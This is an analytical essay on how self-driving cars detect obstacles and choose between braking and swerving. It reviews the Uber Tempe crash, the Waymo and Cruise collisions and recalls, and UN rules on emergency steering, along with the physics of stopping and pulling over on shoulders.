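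The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it recorded no sensor failures. It was in the right lane of a lit road with a 45 mph limit. The woman was crossing from a wide median, where a brick pattern looked like a footpath but signs prohibited crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car but was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show.

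| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
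| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until impact. The car slowed slightly in the last seconds, but only because it planned to turn right at the next intersection.

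The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it often treated her as stationary. The software always treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and considered them obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted a path from the object's type and location. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, so it predicted that she would move up the left lane, parallel to the car. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

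Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, nearly the width of two lanes on that road. A tracker that had kept the woman's earlier positions could have detected that she was moving across the road, however it classified her.

### The one-second delay

Because of the wrong predictions, the car did not brake while it could still have stopped normally. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking force could increase. Within those limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment, the software still predicted that a bicycle would travel up the left lane.

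The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. During that second, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres.

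Even after the delay, the system was not designed to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. Police calculated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard as soon as it detected the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 39.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms and unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the count does not show how many of these followed needless braking.

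The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off, because Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands when the two conflicted.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Still, the system started braking only 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, more than four seconds after Uber's radar had first sensed her. This suggests that even braking that late would probably have been enough if nothing had delayed it further.

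The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking available.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, although the crash is sometimes used as an example of a car failing to see one. When the radar first detected her, she was already about 10 feet out from the median on the car's side of the road, not on a shoulder or sidewalk. Her location mattered because the software's assumptions about where people cross and how objects move in a lane overrode what the sensors had measured.

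### Reporting filled space without naming the object

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into cells and estimate whether each cell is filled, so a branch, a mattress or a crouching motorist can count as an obstacle without belonging to any category.

*Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes* (2024) describes a lidar-based version that adds more detail. It labels filled cells by whether their contents are moving and how reliable the measurement is, and unknown cells by the likely cause, such as a sensor limit or something in the surroundings. The paper demonstrates the method in real driving scenes.

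A shoulder may appear empty because the lidar measured clear ground there, because a van blocks the view, or because a filter removed everything outside the lane. A planner that receives only an object list cannot tell these cases apart, so it would be useful to record why an area is unknown. Engineers could at least mark filtered areas as unknown instead of empty, which would keep the car from assuming it can safely swerve into them.

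Newer occupancy networks can work from cameras alone. Apollo added one in release 10.0 that updates up to five times a second on a single in-car computer. At that rate, a car going 40 mph travels 3.6 metres between updates. Release 11.0 upgraded the design for vehicles such as delivery vans and street sweepers, some of which drive right along the kerb. According to the release notes, which include no figures, the upgraded version is significantly better at detecting kerbs, barriers and potholes.

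Detecting occupancy would probably help most with objects that stay still. It would do less to solve the problem in Tempe, where Uber's software already had a category for unnamed objects but assumed they were stationary and ignored them until they were in the car's path. A planner would have the same problem with an occupancy grid that shows only which cells are filled now. To predict that someone will step off a shoulder, the system also has to estimate how the filled cells are moving.

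Occupancy networks, like other detectors, may be unreliable beyond the road edge if their training data leave out that area. When every filled cell counts as an obstacle, tall grass and spray from wet roads can also cause false alarms, which gives engineers a reason to bring back the location filter.

### What is known about robotaxis

Robotaxi companies disclose little about the filters in their cars. Recalls sometimes reveal a detail, as when Waymo updated its software and maps after a driverless car hit a utility pole in 2024. Apollo and Autoware show which rules are possible and which ones experienced developers have chosen, but not which ones a particular taxi uses. Even Baidu's robotaxis may run different software from the public version of Apollo. Apollo's notes for releases 6.0 to 9.0 describe the published models as intended for research and discourage commercial use.

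An operator can also change a filter with a software update, without any visible change to the car. Crash records from before the update may be a poor guide to how the updated car responds to a person on the shoulder.

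## Braking or swerving: what the car must see before it leaves its lane

If a pallet slides off the truck ahead, the car can brake in its lane or steer onto the shoulder. Either way, it must detect what is in its lane, but before steering it must also confirm that the shoulder is empty for as far as it will travel there. Which manoeuvre needs less room depends mostly on speed.

### Stopping distance and swerving distance

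A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres.

A car that steers with a constant sideways acceleration b moves ½bt² metres sideways in t seconds. It therefore takes √(2y/b) seconds to move y metres sideways, and at speed v it travels v√(2y/b) metres forward in that time. Reaction time adds the same distance to braking and to swerving.

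Doubling the speed doubles the swerving distance but quadruples the braking distance. The two are equal when v = 2a√(2y/b).

Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², both realistic on dry asphalt, and needs to move 2 metres sideways. That is enough for a 1.8-metre-wide car to clear a 1.2-metre-wide pallet in the middle of its path by half a metre. Stopping and swerving then take the same distance at about 13 m/s (47 km/h, or 29 mph).

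| Speed | Braking distance | Distance for a 2-metre swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 4 m | 6 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 11 m | 11 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 20 m | 15 m |
| 45 mph (20 m/s) | 25 m | 16 m |
| 65 mph (29 m/s) | 53 m | 24 m |

The crossover speed also depends on how far the car has to move sideways. It falls to 33 km/h for a 1-metre swerve and rises to 63 km/h for a full lane of 3.6 metres.

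### What the formulas leave out

The swerving formula covers only the swerve until the car clears the pallet, when it is still moving sideways at almost 5 m/s. Stopping this sideways motion at the same 6 m/s² takes another 0.8 seconds and 2 more metres of width. If the car began in the middle of its lane, its right side would end up just past the outer edge of a 3-metre shoulder.

The car can instead start straightening halfway through the swerve, so that it is 2 metres to the side and pointing straight ahead when it reaches the pallet. This takes 2√(y/b) seconds, so at 20 m/s the car needs 23 metres instead of 16. The crossover speed then rises from 47 to 66 km/h, and swerving loses its advantage over braking between those speeds.

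Tyres also limit how hard a car can brake and steer at once. If the road can provide 8.8 m/s² of grip in total, a car braking at 8 m/s² has only about 3.7 m/s² left for steering, because the two forces combine like the sides of a right triangle.

Rain reduces grip, which increases the distance needed to brake more than the distance needed to swerve. With half the grip, the braking distance at 20 m/s doubles to 50 metres, while the distance needed to swerve 2 metres sideways grows from 16 to 23 metres. This difference doesn't make swerving safer in the wet, because a swerving car that exceeds the available grip may slide somewhere its software never checked.

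Steering takes time to build up, too. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 4 metres at 20 m/s, although brakes have a similar delay.

### What each manoeuvre requires of perception

At 20 m/s with a half-second reaction time, a car needs 35 metres of its own lane to stop. As it brakes, a mistake about what is on the shoulder matters only if someone there is about to step into the lane.

To swerve fully onto the shoulder, the car must see much farther ahead. It travels 10 metres while reacting, 33 metres while moving across and straightening, and 25 metres while stopping, a total of 68 metres. Its right side crosses the lane line about 21 metres past where the car was when the pallet fell, so the shoulder must be clear from that point to the 68-metre mark.

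People can also walk into that strip before the car arrives. At 1.4 metres per second, someone has time to walk 1.5 metres near the start of the strip and 6.5 metres near its end. The software therefore has to detect people beyond the shoulder, possibly more than five metres outside the drivable area, where Argoverse 2's labels end.

A swerve can also fail because of a wrong prediction. In Tempe, Uber's software planned to steer around a woman after wrongly predicting that she would stand still.

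Before swerving into an adjacent lane, the car must also see what is behind it. A motorcycle approaching from behind at 10 m/s faster than the car gains about 21 metres during the reaction and the swerve. Braking also risks a collision from behind, but a following driver is supposed to leave room for the car ahead to stop, whereas drivers in the next lane generally don't leave room for a car that suddenly moves across.

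The software can brake for the pallet after detecting that one object, but to swerve it needs good evidence that a large area is empty. An empty object list is weak evidence of this if a filter has removed unknown objects from the area or a van blocks the view. Turning also changes the camera view, which can make detection harder just as the car approaches the shoulder.

### Five seconds in the oncoming lane

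Suppose a truck has stopped in the car's lane on a two-lane road, and the car steers around it through the oncoming lane. Changing lanes with a firm sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 2.2 seconds each way. Passing a 12-metre truck at 20 m/s takes another 0.6 seconds, for a total of about five seconds.

The car travels 100 metres in that time, and so does an oncoming vehicle at the same speed. The car therefore needs 200 metres of clear road before it pulls out, even without allowing for reaction time or a gap when it returns to its lane. If the oncoming vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, the car needs 225 metres.

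Most public datasets can't show whether a detector works at that distance, because their labels stop well short of it. Peri and colleagues list the labelling limits for the first four datasets in this table. The last column shows how soon two vehicles approaching each other would meet if each were travelling at 20 m/s.

| Dataset | Reach of 3D labels | Time until the vehicles meet |
|---|---|---|
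| nuScenes | 50 m | 1.3 s |
| KITTI | 70 m | 1.8 s |
| Waymo's public data | 75 m | 1.9 s |
| Argoverse 2 | 150 m | 3.8 s |
| TruckDrive | 400 m | 10 s |

Only TruckDrive covers a long enough range, and even its model combining lidar and cameras scored poorly beyond 150 metres. Those scores cover debris and people as well as vehicles, so they probably understate how well the model detects an oncoming car. Companies' own sensors and software may also detect objects farther away than any model trained on public data. Still, the published results give little support for assuming that 200 metres of road is clear because it appears empty.

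Saving computing time can delay detection. Peri and colleagues propose running the long-range detector only at every other time step and, in between, assuming that known objects keep moving at a constant speed. They describe this as predicting half a second ahead, which works for a vehicle the system has already found. But a vehicle that has just come over a hill hasn't been detected yet, and in half a second the distance to it shrinks by 20 metres.

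The truck also blocks the view, and no improvement in the detector would solve that. If the truck is 2.5 metres wide and 25 metres ahead, a sensor in the middle of the car can see the centre of the oncoming lane for only 72 metres, and the truck completely hides an oncoming car more than about 90 metres away.

A sensor at the car's left edge could see the centre of the oncoming lane for about 190 metres, so where engineers mount long-range sensors matters a great deal. Staying further back also helps, but a car may not be able to do that in an emergency.

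At 20 mph, five seconds in the oncoming lane requires about 90 metres of clear road, which is much easier to check. Robotaxis edging around double-parked vans on city streets usually travel at these lower speeds, and they can stop if the view is poor.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written by Waymo's own researchers, is the most detailed public account of how a robotaxi company tests emergency manoeuvres. It describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios that Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each one, another road user does something surprising and the Waymo car has to respond. Pedestrians or cyclists are involved in 48% of the scenarios, and vehicles in the rest.

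Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober, alert and already watching the hazard. No real driver is always this attentive. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

For each scenario, the team runs the human model three times, once braking only, once swerving left and once swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcomes, so this standard is harder for Waymo's software to meet. Including the swerves also means that Waymo treats steering as a legitimate way to avoid a crash.

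The software must do at least as well as the model on both total collisions and likely serious injuries. Waymo applies this test to each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, so good results in one group can't offset poor results in another. It also applies the test to all vehicle conflicts together and to all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts together. A collision counts as a serious-injury event when the risk of serious injury exceeds a set threshold, which is 10% for an adult pedestrian and 1.5% for a child.

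Waymo's software met the standard, but the paper doesn't give the number of collisions for either the software or the model, or how often the software steered instead of braking. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen, so the result can't be turned into a crash rate.

The scoring leaves out the risk of a second collision, which matters especially for swerving. After the car stops suddenly or moves into an adjacent lane to avoid a crash, someone who had no part in the original conflict could hit it. Kusano and colleagues excluded these later collisions from the test because estimating them would require predicting other people's behaviour. A swerve that avoids one car but puts the Waymo in front of another could therefore pass.

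The simulations include realistic perception errors, because most of them use sensor data recorded on a test track. Before each launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins and checks that the simulator predicts at least as many collisions as occur on the track. It is harder to verify that the set of scenarios covers enough situations. Reviewers examined 419 simulated collisions based on test drives in which a human had taken over. The set did not yet cover the situations in 106 of them, and Waymo added scenarios for those.

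When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, an older version of Waymo's software braked lightly and passed close by, while an updated version braked earlier and harder. The update had more collisions in that group of simulations, but Waymo accepted it because it still met the standard and behaved more cautiously. This is a single example, but it shows that Waymo sometimes prefers braking even when squeezing past scores better.

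Low speeds may have limited how much steering mattered in these tests. The San Francisco and Phoenix service used roads with limits up to 30 mph, the speed at which braking and a 2-metre swerve need almost exactly the same room. Waymo's earlier service around Chandler, Arizona, used roads with limits up to 45 mph. At that speed, by the simple formula, swerving needs 9 metres less room than braking. Waymo's cars now also drive on freeways, where the difference is much larger, so the 2022 results are a poor guide to how they behave there.

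### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, causing minor injuries.

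Police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and hit her at less than 6 mph. The company's model estimates that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison starts from the Waymo's speed, so it doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

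A slightly lower speed could have mattered. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it took about 0.6 seconds and 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and needed less than half a metre more to stop. From 15 mph, the limit in a school zone that had ended 40 feet before the crash site, it would have stopped in 2.8 metres.

Swerving would have been worse than braking. In 3.2 metres at 17 mph, steering with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² would have moved the car only half a metre to the side and would not have slowed it. The queue blocked the space to the left, and the girl was running to the right.

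The child came from an off-lane area and, according to Waymo, vehicles in the oncoming lane hid her from the car's sensors. The open questions are about prediction and planning, mainly whether the software should have expected a child between the cars and slowed down in advance. NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), in which it asks whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That document describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes it as waiting in the queue. The difference matters because drivers would reasonably expect people to get out of a double-parked car, though outside a school they might also expect people to get out of cars in a queue.

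The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March 2026.

### Cars that entered the oncoming lane

Automated cars have also driven into oncoming lanes when there was no emergency. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software on all 332 of its vehicles in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), one of its robotaxis had made a wide right turn that August, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of it. By early December, Zoox had found 62 cases in which a vehicle had unnecessarily crossed a lane line at or near an intersection, none of which led to a collision.

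Zoox attributed the cases to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. The first is a perception error, even though the car had detected something there, and the other two are planning errors. The recall report doesn't divide the 62 cases among these causes. None of the causes was a failure to detect an oncoming car, but a car that stops across the lane depends on the oncoming driver to notice it.

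The cause is less clear for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision. NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite warning signs. A car could make any of these errors by misreading the markings or by planning a bad path from correct information. NHTSA planned to examine whether the system detects and responds to lane markings and wrong-way signs, and whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

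An earlier investigation of Waymo, opened in May 2024, also included reports of cars driving in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby, according to NHTSA. The agency closed it in July 2025 after two Waymo recalls. The first recall followed the collision with a utility pole. The second concerned gates, chains and similar barriers, according to Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025). Neither recall, then, was aimed at driving in the oncoming lane.

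In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over another lane problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes, and that a second recall that day covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Road workers may be standing in a closed lane.

In these cases, automated cars left their lanes by mistake, and the error often came after detection. The cases provide little evidence about whether a car would notice a person or vehicle in the lane it enters.

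### What UN rules allow

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. Two of these regulations strictly limit emergency steering.

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment and has included an "emergency steering function" since 2018. This driver-assistance feature detects a likely collision and briefly steers the car to avoid it or make it less severe. Under the 2018 rules, it must not take the car off the road or cause a collision with another road user. It also must not steer the car across a lane marking, except to return it to its original lane after a drift or during a lane change. If one side of the lane has no marking, the feature may move the car up to 0.75 metres in that direction.

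UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that drive a car by themselves in its lane on suitable highways. In an emergency, the system may brake as hard as the car can and steer, but the original text forbids it to cross the lane marking.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it moved left to the edge of its lane, it could pass someone standing up to 1.3 metres inside the right-hand line with half a metre of clearance. It could not pass the pallet in the middle of the lane without leaving the lane, because it would have to move at least 1.5 metres sideways even with no clearance.

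At 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, a car can stop in about 17 metres, so having to stay in its lane makes little difference to whether it can avoid a collision. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed ordinary automated lane changes. At 130 km/h, the car needs 82 metres to stop but only 30 to swerve 2 metres, so a rule against crossing the line would prevent it from avoiding far more collisions than at 60 km/h.

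The UN's newer, general rules for automated driving rely more on evidence that the whole system is safe than on fixed limits for each manoeuvre. Kusano and colleagues mention draft UN guidelines from 2022 that would make scenario tests part of certification. The regulation drafted since then requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results and other evidence. This appears to give a car more freedom to cross a lane line in an emergency, if the manufacturer can show how the car checks the space first.

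The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Its own emergency-braking standard, FMVSS 127, includes no steering test.

### Whether to steer at all

The main argument for having the car only brake concerns what happens when its perception is wrong. Suppose an obstacle is still 16 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) when the reaction time has passed. If the car brakes, it hits the obstacle at 12 m/s (27 mph), with about a third of its original energy. If it steers, it just misses the obstacle but hits anyone it failed to detect on the shoulder at close to 45 mph, and that person would have been in no danger had the car stayed in its lane.

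The strength of this argument depends on how often reports of a clear shoulder are wrong, and on what the obstacle is. Hitting an empty pallet at 27 mph may injure nobody, while hitting a pedestrian at that speed could kill them.

The two older UN regulations come close to this position, since they permit steering but generally keep the car in its lane. Such a rule is easy to test, and other drivers don't have to anticipate a car that suddenly changes lanes.

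How cars are trained gives another reason to keep emergency behaviour simple. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about how much training data should show unavoidable accidents. One wants the car to handle these rare events well. The other replies that such training could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so lead to more accidents. Basl and Behrends take neither side and offer no measurements. They argue that engineers have to judge the effect on all driving, so training a car to swerve better isn't worthwhile if it causes more emergencies than it resolves.

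The case for steering is strongest at high speed, where stopping takes much longer than moving aside. Braking also can't prevent every collision, because an oncoming car can hit one that has already stopped. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July 2026 collision in Los Angeles in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo. When another car is approaching head-on, moving onto an empty shoulder may be the only escape.

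Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, supports a conditional version of this view. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, published in 2017, require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Waymo's tests also allow for steering, since their model of a human driver may swerve and the test designers consider whether the car could escape into an adjacent lane.

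Mobileye's condition is sensible, but meeting it requires reliable information about the area the car would enter. A planner could brake first in every emergency, which shortens the distance still to cover and gives the sensors more time. It would steer out of the lane only if it had measured the whole strip as clear, and would treat hidden or filtered areas as occupied. At city speeds, this would rarely rule out a useful swerve, because braking usually needs no more room than swerving. On a freeway, the car would sometimes hit an obstacle it could have avoided by swerving, and better detection on the shoulder would make such collisions less frequent.

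## Pulling over and stopping on shoulders and road edges

Robotaxis rarely swerve in an emergency, but they routinely leave their lanes to pull over for passengers. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Each ride includes a pickup and a drop-off, so Waymo's cars make over a million stops a week, many of them at the kerb.

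An ADS may also have to pull over because something on the car has failed and nobody on board can take over. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre and the stable stop at its end a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and a different stop might be safer.

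### From a fault to a parked car

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left. A report that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators reproduces the ranking, which dates from 2022:

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault, full driving ability | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
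| 3 | Fault that could impair driving | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions, backup takes over | Slows gradually while steering out of high-risk places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

In the last three states, the car then shifts into Park, turns on its hazard lights and waits for a crew. The worst faults therefore make the car stop in its lane, because it can no longer steer reliably to a better place.

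Suppose a state 3 fault occurs at 65 mph (29 m/s) in the right-hand lane of a freeway. The software has to find a stretch of shoulder that is wide and long enough, check for vehicles coming up behind, signal and move across. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car takes 210 metres and about 15 seconds to stop.

A car that does all its braking on the shoulder needs 210 metres of clear shoulder. If it first slows to 30 mph in its lane, it needs only 45 metres, but it spends nearly eight seconds slowing down in front of 65 mph traffic.

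When a car pulls over, the software usually has more time than in a swerve, and it can reject a bad spot and continue to the next one. But a fault that forces the car to stop may also affect the sensors it needs to pull over. If the right-hand lidar has failed, the car may have its poorest measurements of the shoulder just when it has to stop there.

### What the car has to check

A stopping place has to be free of several kinds of hazard, but a detector trained to find road users detects only some of them.

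| Hazard | What the software must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whether anyone is there or about to step in | Someone may be crouching, or hidden behind a vehicle |
| Debris | Whether the car can safely drive over it | It may belong to no known category, and some filters remove unknown objects outside mapped lanes |
| Poles and posts | Their exact position | They are narrow, and the map may leave them out |
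| Drop-offs and ditches | The height and firmness of the ground | There is nothing upright to detect |
| Parked vehicles | Whether the gap is long enough and a door might open | The car must judge distances of a few centimetres |

The edge of a drop-off hides the ground just below it. If a lidar is 2 metres above the road and the ground drops 30 centimetres at an edge 20 metres away, the first 3 metres of lower ground return no laser light. The software has to interpret that gap as a drop. When the edge is 5 metres away, the hidden strip shrinks to 75 centimetres, so the lidar detects more of the lower ground as the car approaches, but the car has less room to change its plan.

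### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed, reportedly 8 mph. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
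- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The report does not explain how the software calculates a damage score. The score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, and in this case the estimate was badly wrong. Without some such estimate, a self-driving car would brake for every plastic bag and twig.

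The software must have detected something at the pole's position, because it assigned the object a score. Detection range was not the problem either, because at 8 mph a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 3 metres. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, describes the defect as a failure to "avoid" a pole or similar object and does not mention a failure to detect one.

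Waymo recalled all 672 of its vehicles that could drive without a human. It updated their software to respond better to poles and updated their map to include hard road edges around poles. Every vehicle had both updates by 6 June, four days before Waymo filed the recall report.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, considers the map change a workaround. In his view, the map correctly showed the alley as drivable, because the whole surface was drivable except where a pole stood. The software recognised the pole but treated hitting it as acceptable, so the same error could have caused a collision with a utility pole anywhere.

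Koopman's reading of the map change is persuasive, since a mapped edge protects only objects that somebody has put on the map, and would not help with a temporary post or a person. But his account goes beyond the evidence in two places. The recall report does not state that the software recognised the object as a utility pole. It also describes the map update as ensuring that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the map had fallen short of the company's own rules.

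Koopman also suspects the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, many ordinary trips through alleys could have failed to reveal the fault, since it would appear only when the car steered toward the edge. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street ahead against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car then hit her, stopped, and pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

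Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Its partly redacted report, which Cruise included in the filing, gives this sequence:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the Cruise software predicts that neither will enter its path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
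| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software detects occupied space ahead and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
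| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that the lidars used to locate collisions could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

Without that error, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, as it was designed to do after a frontal collision. For a side impact, Cruise had specified a milder response, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

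Losing the "pedestrian" label did not affect this choice, because after a collision Cruise's software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. This caution about what the car had hit was appropriate, but the software had the wrong information about where it was.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because of the wheel speeds, without detecting that someone was trapped. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

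Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and investigated before moving. Koopman argues that after any collision, the car should wait for its remote staff and move only when it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be under the car. The timing supports this, because Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second and was already moving.

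Koopman suggests that public anger over stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane so quickly. According to Exponent's report, the manoeuvre was meant to move the car away from active traffic. That is sensible after many faults, but it was dangerous after this one.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, the company had failed to disclose the second movement. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds to collisions. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

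The collision shows that a car preparing to pull over also needs reliable information about the space right next to its body, which its roof sensors may not cover. It is not evidence that detection is worse on shoulders, because the woman was in the car's own lane and then underneath the car.

### Driverless vehicles on freeways

Stopping on a freeway shoulder is harder because traffic is fast, and harder still for trucks because they are large. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight in driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. Federal rules require a truck driver who stops on a shoulder to set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. In October 2025, regulators allowed Aurora to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that California's new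 rules of April 2026 cleared the way for tests of autonomous trucks there too.

Operators publish little about how well their vehicles detect people on shoulders. Aurora said in 2025 that its system had detected pedestrians in the dark from hundreds of metres away. This shows what the sensors can do at their best, but not how often they miss people, and it does not separate people on the shoulder from people in the lane.

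Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, according to company figures cited by Sataua. This is strong evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole, but it can't be converted into a detection rate for shoulders because it also depends on prediction, braking and how often people are there.

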